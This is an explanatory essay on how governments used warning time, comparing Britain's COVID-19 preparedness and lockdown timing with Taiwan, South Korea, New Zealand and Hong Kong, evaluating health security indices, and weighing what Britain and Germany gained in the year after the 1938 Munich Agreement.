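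The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was mild for most people, and much of Britain's stockpiled equipment stayed in storage. An official review called the response "proportionate and effective", but added that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff. Hallett thinks the experience gave governments false confidence in their readiness.

The government's next pandemic strategy, published in 2011, was for influenza. It assumed that no one could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating patients and keeping services running. Tracing and isolating every contact seemed pointless under that assumption, though this had worked against SARS. Ministers largely abandoned the strategy once COVID-19 arrived.

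Two exercises in 2016 gave officials a chance to find these gaps. In February, Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease that had recently spread through South Korean hospitals. Participants asked for more work on quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment. In October, Exercise Cygnus simulated a severe flu pandemic, and its organisers concluded that Britain's plans and resources were inadequate. The government had completed only eight of their 22 recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

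Preparing to leave the European Union without a deal took up much of the time officials could have spent on other emergency planning. The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, found that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to this work. The work helped the pandemic response in some ways, such as by improving officials' understanding of how medicines reach the country. But it delayed pandemic planning when officials were supposed to be acting on the lessons of the exercises.

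Some of the missing preparations would have been cheap. Scientists can design a study in advance and keep it ready to start when an outbreak begins, for example to measure how many people have a new virus or test whether a restriction works. Between 2009 and January 2020, Britain committed about £3.8 million to nine contracts for these *hibernated* studies, while its main funder of health research was spending more than £1 billion a year. Hallett recommends a much larger programme.

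### The last weeks of warning

On 21 January 2020 the World Health Organization issued its first situation report on the new virus. Britain's lockdown began 62 days later. In that time the American and British governments could have ordered equipment, expanded testing and advised people to reduce contact, though they could not have made up for years of neglect.

The US health department placed its first bulk order for N95s on 12 March, 51 days after the CDC announced the first American case. Fortune (2020) reported that the stockpile would not receive large deliveries until the end of April. An order in late January would have faced less competition, though China's mask use was already rising and factories could not have met the full demand.

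In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* (November 2025), Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". The governments of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that the virus could infect up to 80% of the population in a reasonable worst case, and they were learning that they could not test and trace enough people. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Boris Johnson still chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, that month, and that work slowed during the half-term school holiday.

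On 16 March the government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. The inquiry concludes that ordering the lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of those in the first wave.

*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) attributes the estimate to Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. Calculations of this kind take the fall in transmission that followed the real lockdown and move it a week earlier. They assume that people would have obeyed an order on 16 March just as they obeyed the one on 23 March, and that the lockdown caused most of the fall.

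A simplified version shows why a single week matters so much. If infections double every $d$ days, and deaths are proportional to the number of infections when the lockdown starts, then starting a week earlier prevents this share of deaths:

$$1-2^{-7/d}$$

If infections were doubling every 3.5 days, the earlier lockdown would have prevented 75% of deaths. The inquiry's figure of 48% corresponds to a doubling time of about 7.4 days. If people had already become so cautious that infections were doubling only every 14 days, the share would be 29%, or about 14,000 deaths. The result depends heavily on how fast the virus was spreading in the week before the lockdown, which scientists had to infer from later deaths and hospital admissions because few people were being tested.

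Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the inquiry presents speculative modelling as historical fact. They have a point about the wording, since the inquiry's report says an earlier lockdown "would have" had this result. The 1 July cut-off is another weakness. A smaller first wave would have left more people without immunity in the autumn, before vaccines were available, so an earlier lockdown might have postponed some deaths rather than prevented them. But neither objection shows that the delay was harmless. Infections were still rising in mid-March, and waiting let more people catch the virus. The number of deaths is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

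The inquiry suggests that Britain might have avoided a lockdown altogether if the government had asked people to keep their distance, and households with symptoms to isolate, before 16 March. Better testing and tracing would have made that more likely, because officials could have seen where the virus was spreading and asked fewer people to stay at home. Hallett blames the weak testing and tracing system on flawed pandemic planning. Preparing mainly for influenza therefore made the lost weeks of February more harmful, because a government that acted late and lacked enough tests had few options except to restrict everyone.

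## Which places used the time after SARS, MERS and border closures

Taiwan and South Korea entered 2020 with working systems for finding and isolating infected people before a virus spread widely, which Britain lacked. They had built much of these systems after coronavirus outbreaks that went badly, SARS in Taiwan in 2003 and MERS in South Korea in 2015. New Zealand and Hong Kong relied more on closed borders, which gave them most of 2021 to vaccinate people before the virus reached them. New Zealand used that time to vaccinate nearly all of its older residents, but Hong Kong did not.

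### Taiwan after SARS

SARS killed 181 people in Taiwan, out of 668 likely cases, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*. Part of the system Taiwan used in 2020 is older than that outbreak. In 1999 the government rewrote its law on communicable diseases and merged several offices into Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control. The law divides the country into disease-control regions and provides for a central body to coordinate other agencies in an emergency, as Lin, Wu and Wu (2020) explain in *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*. After SARS, Taiwan added a permanent national command centre, put infrared thermometers in every airport to detect passengers with a fever, and kept the quarantine procedures it had worked out in 2003.

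Taiwan then recognised the danger and decided what to do with almost no delay. On 31 December 2019, the day China reported 27 cases of an unexplained pneumonia, officials began health checks on flights from Wuhan. From 5 January they tested for 26 known viruses in recent visitors to Wuhan who had a fever or a cough, according to *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies*. Meanwhile, government laboratories had started work on a test for the new disease. The epidemic command centre opened on 20 January, one day before Taiwan found its first case, and coordinated more than 100 measures in the first 50 days of the outbreak.

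On 7 February 2020, Taiwan barred foreigners who had recently been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao. Residents returning from mainland China had to stay at home for 14 days, and officials monitored people in quarantine electronically. These measures probably did more than the airport temperature checks, which miss infected passengers who have no fever. *How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19* (Hwang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that Taiwan had counted 440 cases and 7 deaths by 6 June and had found no local infection since 13 April.

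### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a single traveller brought MERS to South Korea. The disease spread through 17 hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* puts the loss in tourism revenue alone at $2.6 billion. Government auditors later found that officials started tracing contacts too late, and stopped too early because they did not consider that the virus might spread inside hospitals.

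Testing was also slow to expand. At first the national disease agency did every test itself. According to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, 17 local government laboratories joined on 30 May, 5 commercial ones on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. The number of tests kept rising in early June while patient numbers fell, because the laboratories were still catching up with demand.

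In 2016 the health ministry published a review of the outbreak, concluding that tracing, isolation and quarantine had ended it without any new drug or vaccine. These methods depend on finding patients quickly, so tests became a priority. The government created an emergency procedure that lets laboratories use a new test before full approval. Parliament added an article on public disclosure of information during epidemics to the infectious disease law, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*. Hospitals built more negative-pressure rooms, where air flows in but not out, and gained a computer system that alerts staff when a patient has visited an affected country.

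South Korea did not finish everything it had planned. *COVID-19 in South Korea* notes that the country never built its specialised infectious-disease hospitals, and that its disease agency was still part of the health ministry when COVID-19 arrived. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*, a 2026 legal review, says the reforms after MERS dealt mainly with infections inside hospitals. During the pandemic, legislators had to add rules for spread in the wider community. In this respect South Korea had prepared for its last outbreak, much as Britain had prepared for influenza. But testing and tracing work against many diseases, so a plan designed for MERS was still useful against COVID-19.

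### Test approval in South Korea and the United States

South Korea announced its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020, a day before the United States. By then its officials were working with biotechnology companies, which had started on test kits soon after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. In late January the government opened its emergency procedure to these kits. According to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*, laboratories could use authorised kits from 4 February, though *COVID-19 in South Korea* dates the first approval to 7 February. Before the end of February, the country could process more than 15,000 tests a day. It later had 633 testing sites, including drive-through clinics, and could process more than 20,000 tests a day.

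American regulators also authorised their first test on 4 February, a CDC kit for public health laboratories, but many of those laboratories soon found that it gave unreliable results. Regulators did not let qualified hospital and private laboratories start using their own tests without prior authorisation until 29 February. South Korea had approved a test at almost the same time as the United States, but it had several manufacturers and many laboratories ready to make and run tests, while the United States depended on one faulty kit.

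By the end of 2020, the United States had recorded nearly 350,000 deaths from COVID-19 and South Korea just over 900. Per person, the American toll was about 60 times as high. *Incapacitated*, an essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, attributes the vast majority of the American deaths to failures in testing, tracing and support for people in isolation. That is too confident, because the two countries also differed in how readily people wore masks and how easily officials could control the borders. Still, the weeks the United States lost in testing made every later measure harder.

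### Spike-protein research

Research on MERS also produced knowledge, which governments did not have to store or maintain. Coronaviruses enter human cells using a spike protein, which changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. A vaccine works best if it trains the immune system to recognise the spike before this change, but the early shape is unstable and easily flips into the later one.

Pallesen and colleagues solved this problem for MERS by replacing parts of the spike with proline, a rigid building block that stops a key section from refolding. *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, a review published in June 2019, reports that the altered protein produced stronger antibodies than the natural spike did, and that they worked against a broader range of MERS viruses. When the new coronavirus appeared six months later, vaccine designers could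 make the same change at positions 986 and 987 of its spike. *Gag Virus-like Particles Functionalized with SARS-CoV-2 Variants* explains that the change also makes the protein easier to produce in quantity.

The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines both used this design. AstraZeneca's vaccine used the unaltered spike and also prevented many deaths, so the design was an improvement but not essential. It was an unusually durable use of warning time because a published method needs no upkeep, while masks expire and trained contact tracers may leave. The method also worked on a virus that nobody had seen when the research began.

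MERS had killed 947 of the 2,627 people with confirmed infections since 2012, according to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine* (2026), and regulators have still not approved a vaccine against it.

### Border closures and vaccination in New Zealand and Hong Kong

A border closure gives a place time to prepare by delaying the virus's arrival. It does not make anyone immune, so its value depends on what people do before the virus gets in.

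New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020 and kept it closed for 709 days. Returning residents had to spend 14 days in a quarantine facility. The virus escaped from these facilities several times, and the government used tracing and lockdowns to stop the resulting outbreaks. Hong Kong also contained the virus for almost two years, recording only 213 deaths by the end of 2021. Both places began mass vaccination in February 2021, which gave them about ten months before Omicron, a much more contagious variant, began spreading worldwide.

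New Zealand and Hong Kong used the months before Omicron arrived very differently. *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, 2022) reports that 95% of New Zealanders aged 60 and over had two vaccine doses, compared with 49% in Hong Kong. Infections rose similarly in both places once Omicron arrived, but daily deaths peaked at 2.1 per million people in New Zealand and 38 per million in Hong Kong, one of the highest rates anywhere during the pandemic.

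In Hong Kong, vaccination rates were lowest among the people most likely to die. The death rates below cover 6 January to 21 March 2022.

| Age in Hong Kong | Had two doses by 23 December 2021 | Deaths per million with no dose | Deaths per million with two or more doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 63% | 2,784 | 108 |
| 70–79 | 45% | 5,841 | 396 |
| 80 and over | 18% | 17,250 | 2,696 |

These figures probably exaggerate the difference vaccination made. Smith and colleagues seem to have divided the deaths by the number of people in each group near the end of the wave, when many older residents had just received their doses. This makes the unvaccinated group too small and its death rate too high. For everyone aged 60 and over, their method gives unvaccinated people 21 times the risk of death of people with two doses. Using the December numbers instead gives about 6 times, which is too low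 because it makes the unvaccinated group too large.

Vaccination would have saved many lives on either calculation. Two doses for all residents aged 60 and over would have prevented 50% to 75% of the 5,655 deaths in that group, assuming the unvaccinated were otherwise as healthy as vaccinated people their age. That may not be true of very frail people. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of a third dose, which only 2% of people over 80 had received.

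By December, 80% of Hong Kong residents in their thirties, forties and fifties had two doses, so a vaccine shortage does not explain the low coverage. Smith and colleagues say the reasons are unclear, but they cite a June 2021 survey in which 57% of participants were hesitant about vaccination or opposed to it. Other research found doubts about the vaccines' safety, effectiveness and origin.

The preparedness paradox may also have discouraged vaccination, since an 80-year-old in a city with hardly any infections could see more risk in a new vaccine than in the virus. Policy seems to have reinforced this reluctance. Hong Kong's government intended to keep containing the virus however many people got vaccinated, according to *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves*, whereas Singapore's planned to contain it only until vulnerable people were vaccinated. At the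 worst point of their Omicron waves, daily deaths from all causes were 169% above normal in Hong Kong and 34% in Singapore.

Hong Kong vaccinated its oldest residents quickly once the danger was visible. Two-dose coverage among people aged 80 and over rose from 18% to 39% in the three months to 21 March, more than it had risen in the previous ten months. The city could therefore have vaccinated many more of them in 2021 if it had treated the task as urgent.

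New Zealand had other advantages. It is far less crowded, and a smaller share of its older people live in care homes, where infections spread easily. More than 90% of its over-70s had also received a booster by May 2022. These differences make it impossible to attribute the whole gap in deaths to the first two doses, but New Zealand also used the time it had gained to give those boosters.

Evidence from other countries is harder to interpret. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared age-adjusted excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, across 193 jurisdictions in 2020 and 2021. Five places that openly tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the rest averaged 167 more. Longer bans on foreign arrivals were associated with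 fewer excess deaths among islands that imposed them, but not among other countries, where those that never imposed a full ban had the lowest average.

A long closure may also be a result of success. A country that has kept a virus out has good reason to stay closed, but closure gains little once thousands of people are infected. When Boyd and colleagues took government corruption into account for the 19 islands with suitable data, the link between longer closures and fewer deaths was no longer statistically significant. Their figures also stop in December 2021, so they can't show whether a place prepared for reopening. Hong Kong, which was not in the study, would have looked like one of the great successes of the pandemic at that date.

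### Does measured preparedness predict results?

The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first, Britain second, Singapore 24th and China 51st. Researchers soon tested it against deaths from COVID-19. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* used deaths up to July 2020 and found that higher preparedness scores correlated weakly with more reported deaths rather than fewer. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similarly negative conclusion for the mostly rich members of the OECD.

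These early comparisons had serious flaws. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations and count deaths more completely. The virus also reached many of them first, so they were at a later stage of the epidemic when early deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among large European Union members and Britain, higher scores went with more deaths per person in early 2020 but with fewer by July 2021.

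Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both age and under-reporting. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

$$\text{mortality ratio}=\frac{\text{excess deaths}}{\sum_i (\text{US death rate at age } i)\times(\text{population at age } i)}$$

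If a country had 5,000 excess deaths where American rates would have produced 10,000, its ratio is 0.5. Across 183 countries, after adjusting for national income, each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, or about 2,100 fewer deaths in this example.

The result depends on which estimate of excess deaths is used. Ledesma and colleagues used one from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre. When they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link disappeared. Many poor countries keep incomplete death records, so all such estimates rely partly on modelling, and they differ most where records are worst. Several members of the team worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to publish the index, though they did report the unfavourable results.

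In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues also used IHME estimates, but studied infections separately from deaths among the infected. They found no meaningful link between either outcome and the index, or a similar assessment by the World Health Organization. Their analysis covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for a longer list of national characteristics, such as altitude, season and body weight. Joseph Dieleman, one of the team, told Devex that "we tortured the data" in search of a relationship.

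Newer studies suggest that national wealth accounts for much of the disagreement. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of missing records by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death counts. Countries with higher scores on the index tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but most of this link disappeared when the team analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. Smaller groups make a real effect harder to detect, and the sample contains few poor countries. Even so, the index seems better at separating rich countries from poorer ones than at ranking countries with similar incomes, and a government comparing itself with its neighbours would need the latter.

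Boyd, Baker and Wilson's December 2025 study, *The Global Health Security Index*, found that a country's score on the index predicted deaths only in countries that are not islands. The link in those countries held after adjusting for income and corruption. A non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. Islands had far fewer deaths on average, whatever their score.

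### Geography, trust and recent experience

Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, and South Korea is effectively one, because almost nobody crosses its land border with the North. This made it easier for all three to screen or stop travellers. But Britain is also an island and had a much worse first wave, so geography helped only governments that used it early.

Bollyky and colleagues favour trust as the explanation. Countries where more people trusted their government, or one another, had fewer infections. If trust caused the difference, there would have been about 40% fewer infections worldwide had every country had at least as much trust between people as Denmark. For trust in government, the figure is 13%. Higher trust also went with higher vaccination rates in middle-income and rich countries, which fits the hesitancy in Hong Kong. The team warns that its method can't establish causes.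 Some of the surveys date from the pandemic, when governments that were coping well may have gained trust as a result. Trust had no clear relationship with the share of infected people who died.

Recent experience helped Taiwan and South Korea. Their officials could reuse existing procedures, and many South Koreans still remembered MERS and readily accepted health advice. South Koreans also often wore masks already because of air pollution, a habit unrelated to preparedness.

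However, experience of an earlier outbreak was neither necessary nor sufficient for handling COVID-19 well. New Zealand had almost no SARS cases in 2003 and still did very well. Hong Kong had one of the world's worst SARS outbreaks, with 299 deaths. That experience may have helped the city keep COVID-19 out for two years, but too few of its oldest residents got vaccinated in that time.

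## How Britain and Germany used the year after Munich

A government that postpones a war gives its opponent the same extra months to prepare, unlike a country that delays a virus by closing its border.

At Munich on 30 September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Nazi Germany annex the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia with about three million people, most of them ethnic Germans. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told a crowd that the agreement meant "peace for our time". Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939 and invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain declared war two days later. Britain's air defences had improved greatly in those eleven months, but Germany had gained a stronger army, Czech weapons and factories, and a pact with the Soviet Union. Historians still disagree about which side gained more.

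### How a side can grow and still lose ground

Suppose one country has 10 army divisions and its rival has 20. Over the next year the first country adds 10 and the rival adds 30. The first country has doubled its army but fallen from half its rival's strength to two-fifths. If the rival had added only 10, the first country would have risen to two-thirds.

In general, if the two sides start with $A$ and $B$ and add $a$ and $b$, a delay improves the first side's relative position only if

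$$\frac{a}{A}>\frac{b}{B}$$

so it has to grow by a larger percentage than its rival. Equal additions therefore help the weaker side. Air Marshal Robert Saundby, a deputy head of Britain's bomber force during the war, defended Munich with this arithmetic in The Press' *Britain's 1939 Defences* (1953). If Germany had three times as many modern aircraft as Britain in 1938, and each side then added as many as Britain had started with, the odds against Britain fell from 3 to 1 to 2 to 1.

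Gaining or losing an ally can change the military balance much faster than arms production can. Suppose a country with 10 divisions faces a rival with 20. An ally with another 10 divisions would make the two sides equal. If the rival then occupied the ally and used the captured weapons to equip 5 new divisions, the country would face 25 divisions with only 10, even though neither side had built any new weapons.

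### Britain's air defences in 1938 and 1939

During the Munich crisis the British government ordered an emergency deployment of its home defences. Collier (1957), in *The Eve of the War*, a chapter of the official history, calls the result "a convincing demonstration of unreadiness for war". Only five fighter squadrons had modern aircraft, all Hurricanes, whose guns did not yet work above 15,000 feet. The Spitfire, a faster fighter, had entered service only that August, according to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1938*. Nearly 50,000 part-time soldiers reported for duty with the air and coast defences, but only about a third of the planned anti-aircraft guns and searchlights were available. Some of this equipment did not work or came with the wrong ammunition.

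The table combines Collier's figures with those in a London School of Economics thesis by Grimwood (1996), *Aftermath of Munich*.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter squadrons ready for war | 29 | 39 |
| Squadrons with Hurricanes | 5 | 16 |
| Squadrons with Spitfires | 1, partly equipped | 10 |
| Radar | partial cover, from the Wash to Dungeness | 20 stations working |
| Heavy anti-aircraft guns | 334, of which 44 were modern | 695, of which 425 were modern |
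| Barrage balloons in place | 142 | 624 |
| Aircraft delivered during the month | 326, including 40 fighters | 781, including 93 fighters |
| Army divisions for France at the start of a war | 2, badly equipped | 4 planned |

Radar mattered as much as the new fighters. Radar stations detected approaching aircraft by radio, so commanders could keep fighters on the ground until they knew where to send them. In 1939 the equipment was still imperfect, and no station for tracking low-flying aircraft was ready.

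Britain more than doubled its heavy anti-aircraft guns between October 1938 and the outbreak of war, but the number it needed grew faster. Planners had added new places to defend, including the fleet's bases in Scotland, so the army went from having 35% of the guns in its approved programme to 31% of the new total.

### How much of this began before Munich

Most of the RAF's new aircraft came from decisions made before Munich. In spring 1938 the government stopped insisting that rearmament must not disturb ordinary business, and let the Air Ministry order almost everything the factories could make. Officials estimated that this would produce at most 4,000 aircraft by April 1939 and 8,000 in the following twelve months. The monthly deliveries in Grimwood's thesis add up to 4,052 aircraft for the first period and 8,585 for the second, close to the forecast made months before Munich. The army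 was already receiving its first modern anti-aircraft guns in 1938, and part of the radar chain was working.

The postponement gave these programmes eleven more months to deliver before the fighting started. Ministers' decisions after Munich mainly changed which aircraft Britain would have. Kingsley Wood, the air minister, announced that fighters would have priority over bombers. On 7 November 1938 the Cabinet approved 3,700 extra fighters in principle and allowed the Air Ministry to order half of them. The RAF converted some Blenheim bombers into fighters because it could not equip every squadron with Hurricanes and Spitfires and still keep a reserve. It also set up six repair depots and began a system for new pilots to finish their training outside the front-line squadrons.

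The military historian Williamson Murray (2014) thinks the British government did very little after Munich. He describes the first six months as wasted and says that the Cabinet increased its fighter order only by extending a two-year contract to three years. Collier reports a new urgency in the factories, which built about a quarter more Hurricanes and Spitfires than expected. The two accounts can be reconciled, because fighter deliveries rose from 40 in September 1938 to 140 the following May, but few of those aircraft could have come from orders placed in November. Murray also notes that the factories were running ahead of their contracts.

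The months after Britain declared war were at least as useful to it as the year after Munich. Britain received 1,019 new fighters from October 1938 to August 1939 and another 1,951 from September 1939 to June 1940. About two-thirds of the fighters delivered between Munich and the Battle of Britain, the air campaign of summer 1940, arrived during the war. For most of those wartime months, Germany did not attack in the west.

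### The army's late start

Chamberlain readily supported fighters, anti-aircraft guns and air-raid precautions because they were plainly defensive. He resisted a larger army, which Britain would need only if it sent troops to fight in Europe. One of his closest advisers, Horace Wilson, also warned that changes in defence policy might provoke Germany. When the war minister, Leslie Hore-Belisha, proposed a bigger force in autumn 1938, ministers referred the question to another committee.

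Two things changed Chamberlain's mind. In January 1939 there were rumours that Germany would invade the Netherlands, from which German aircraft could easily reach Britain. France also wanted British soldiers to replace the Czechoslovak army, which it had lost as an ally. When colleagues complained about the cost, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told them he would "sooner be bankrupt in peace than beaten in a war". Murray dates Chamberlain's concession to late February, so the army lost almost five of the eleven months waiting for a decision.

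The British government moved faster after Germany occupied Prague in March 1939. It decided to double the part-time Territorial Army to 24 divisions and introduced conscription. The new divisions needed weapons, but the Ministry of Supply, a new department for equipping the army, was not fully working until 1 August. Firms were also waiting 50 to 60 weeks for machine tools. A factory that ordered tools in March 1939 could have received them between February and May 1940, and Germany attacked France on 10 May that year.

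Tanks were especially scarce. From October 1938 to August 1939, British factories delivered only 125 cruiser and infantry tanks, the types meant for serious fighting, along with 723 light ones. Britain was still forming its first armoured division in France when Germany attacked. Grimwood concludes that the government used the year much better in the air than on land, and he holds Chamberlain largely responsible for the army's weakness.

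The navy's gains were also modest. It got money for twenty escort ships, a few minesweepers and the dredging of two silted harbours. It also got permission to buy 2,200 tons of armour plate from Czechoslovakia, which Germany took over four months later.

### What Germany gained from Czechoslovakia

Germany's largest gain was that it no longer faced the Czechoslovak army. Czechoslovakia mobilised on 23 September 1938 and had more than a million troops under arms within five days, according to The Smart Set's *Before It's Too Late*, an interview with the historian P. E. Caquet. Collier puts the army at about 30 divisions and Grimwood at 35. Many of these divisions could have fought from mountains and fortifications along the border. The Munich Agreement gave most of those fortifications to Germany, and the Czechs did not resist when German troops marched into Prague in March 1939.

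The occupation also gave Germany the Czechoslovak army's weapons. Hitler claimed to have taken 1,582 aircraft, 2,175 field guns, 469 armoured vehicles and more than a million rifles. A Czechoslovak source gives lower figures for aircraft (1,231) and rifles (630,000). Grimwood says the weapons were enough to equip 15 infantry divisions. According to Murray, the Germans used them to equip four infantry divisions and the units of the Waffen-SS, the Nazi Party's own troops, that later fought in France. They sold much of the rest to Balkan countries for foreign currency. Czech gold helped pay for imports such as oil, and the Skoda works went on making weapons for Germany until 1945.

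Czech tanks made the most visible difference. In 1938 Germany had three *panzer* (armoured) divisions, all equipped with outdated light tanks. It had six a year later and ten in May 1940. Three of those ten used Czech tanks, some captured and some built in Czech factories under German control. Murray argues that the ten divisions only just broke through the French defences in the Ardennes forest, so having three fewer could have changed the result.

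Germany also had another year to work on the Westwall, its line of fortifications facing France. In September 1938 the line was unfinished, and invading Czechoslovakia would have used nearly all of Germany's usable divisions. Murray estimates that only a handful could have guarded the French border. Germany's submarine fleet grew from 36 to 57, though only 26 of the 57 were large enough for the Atlantic.

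Germany's air force grew more slowly, from 2,847 first-line aircraft to 3,609, an increase of 27%. British factories built 54% as many aircraft as German factories in 1938 and 96% as many in 1939. More than half of the British aircraft built in 1939 were trainers and other non-combat types, so this comparison overstates Britain's immediate strength. The production figures still show a relative gain for Britain, while the comparison on land clearly does not.

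### Economic strain and the Soviet pact

Rearmament had pushed the German economy close to a crisis by the time of Munich. Industry lacked the foreign currency to import enough raw materials, and oil stocks were almost exhausted. A German defence committee reported that if the tension had lasted beyond 10 October, "a catastrophe" would have been inevitable. In January 1939 Hitler cut the armed forces' supply of steel by 30%, copper by 20% and aluminium by 47%. Murray concludes that Germany could not have sustained a major war in 1938, although he doesn't think its economy would have collapsed.

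The shortages also limited what Germany could do with the extra year. In October 1938 Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, announced a plan to expand it fivefold, which was far beyond the country's means. The army, navy and air force competed for the same materials, and no ministry could settle their disputes. The official in charge of aircraft design also insisted that the Junkers 88, a long-range bomber suitable for attacking Britain, be able to dive steeply, which delayed mass production until well into 1940.

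On 23 August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact. Germany no longer had to fear a Soviet attack when it invaded Poland, and it could buy raw materials from the Soviet Union that a British naval blockade would otherwise have cut off. Britain had counted on the blockade as one of its main weapons. Murray argues that Germany had little chance of Soviet help in September 1938.

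The delay did not make the Nazi-Soviet pact inevitable, because Britain and France were also negotiating with the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939. Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* describes a dispute about why those talks failed. Michael Jabara Carley, who worked in the Moscow archives, believes an alliance was available and blames Chamberlain's hostility to communism. Keith Neilson thinks the British had good reasons to examine Soviet offers critically. The Allies could not have relied on Soviet troops in 1938 either. To reach Czechoslovakia, the troops would have had to cross Poland or Romania, and some French officials doubted that either country would let them through, according to *What's the context* (2013) on the British government's history blog.

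### Did Chamberlain mean to buy time?

Chamberlain's intentions don't settle whether Britain benefited from the delay, because a leader can gain time by accident. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent war permanently. On this account, British leaders believed by 1936 that Germany had become stronger, but that British rearmament would reverse the balance by the end of the decade. They made concessions to Germany, a policy known as appeasement, mainly to postpone the fight until then. Andrew Barros, Talbot Imlay and Evan Resnick replied in *Correspondence* (2009), and the debate has continued.

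Grimwood argues the opposite, that Chamberlain wanted to prevent war, not merely postpone it. On 19 March 1939, four days after German troops entered Prague, Chamberlain wrote to one of his sisters that he never accepted "the view that war is inevitable". His resistance to a larger army is also hard to explain if he firmly expected to fight Germany within a year or two. Other historians combine the two motives. James Levy, in Peden's summary, thinks appeasement aimed first to prevent war and only second to delay it.

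Chamberlain's hope for peace affected how Britain used the year. He could approve fighters because they would not threaten Germany and would be useful if war came anyway. He had more reason to avoid conscription and a large army, which might have lost him the cooperation of the trade unions. But the aircraft factories kept delivering planes regardless of what he privately expected.

At least one senior official did give military reasons for waiting. Ten days before the agreement, General Hastings Ismay, secretary of the committee that coordinated British defence planning, sent the Cabinet a note, which The National Archives has published. He predicted that Germany would gain on land by absorbing Czechoslovakia, but that Britain, with enough effort, could catch up in air defence or greatly narrow the gap. He thought that air attack was Britain's greatest danger and Germany's only chance of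 a quick victory, so he concluded that it would be better to fight in 6 to 12 months.

Ismay was right about both changes. But his conclusion depended on giving the change in the air more weight than the change on land, and the government never properly examined that choice. Murray says one minister, Oliver Stanley, asked how the balance would look after a year without Czechoslovakia. He asked so late that the military chiefs never finished a study.

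### A land war in 1938 or an air campaign in 1940

Murray and Caquet think Germany gained more from the delay. If war had begun in October 1938, a German army with three weak panzer divisions and few reserves would have had to attack Czechoslovakia, which was mobilised and well armed. France and Britain would have had overwhelming naval superiority, and Germany would have been short of oil. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the agreement, argued similarly in his 1948 history that there was no merit in putting off a war for a year if it then became much harder to win (quoted by the International Churchill Society, 2015).

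Senior RAF officers usually thought Britain was better off not fighting in 1938. John Slessor, who helped run the Air Ministry's planning, remembered feeling "profound relief" that Britain did not have to face German bombers that year. Robert Saundby believed Britain would have had no hope of winning the Battle of Britain if it had been fought in September 1938.

He was probably right about such a battle, but Germany could hardly have fought it in 1938. In summer 1940 the German air force flew from captured airfields in France and the Low Countries, close enough for fighters to escort the bombers. In 1938 it would have had to fly from Germany with older bombers, and one German air staff officer thought it could inflict only pinpricks on Britain. According to Collier, the air force also had too few fully trained bomber crews in September 1938, with 744 for 1,040 serviceable bombers. Murray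 puts the share of German aircraft ready for operations much lower, at barely over half, which is hard to reconcile with Collier's figures.

British ministers did not know how weak the threat of German bombing was in 1938. Flying back over London from a meeting with Hitler before Munich, Chamberlain imagined a German bomber following the same route above thousands of unprotected homes. This fear was exaggerated at the time but much more realistic two years later, after France had fallen. Germany's gains on land in the year after Munich helped it defeat France and so threaten Britain with the air attack that the new British fighters and radar stations then had to stop.

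Murray's case depends on Britain and France acting on Germany's weakness, and France was very reluctant to fight. On 29 September its foreign minister begged the British ambassador to tell Chamberlain that a settlement was vital "at almost any price". Murray himself expects the French army would have made few attacks across the German border. If it had stayed behind its defences, Germany might have defeated an unaided Czechoslovakia and captured the same factories. Even then, Germany would have lost men, tanks and fuel, and the Czechs would have had a chance to destroy whatever they could not hold.

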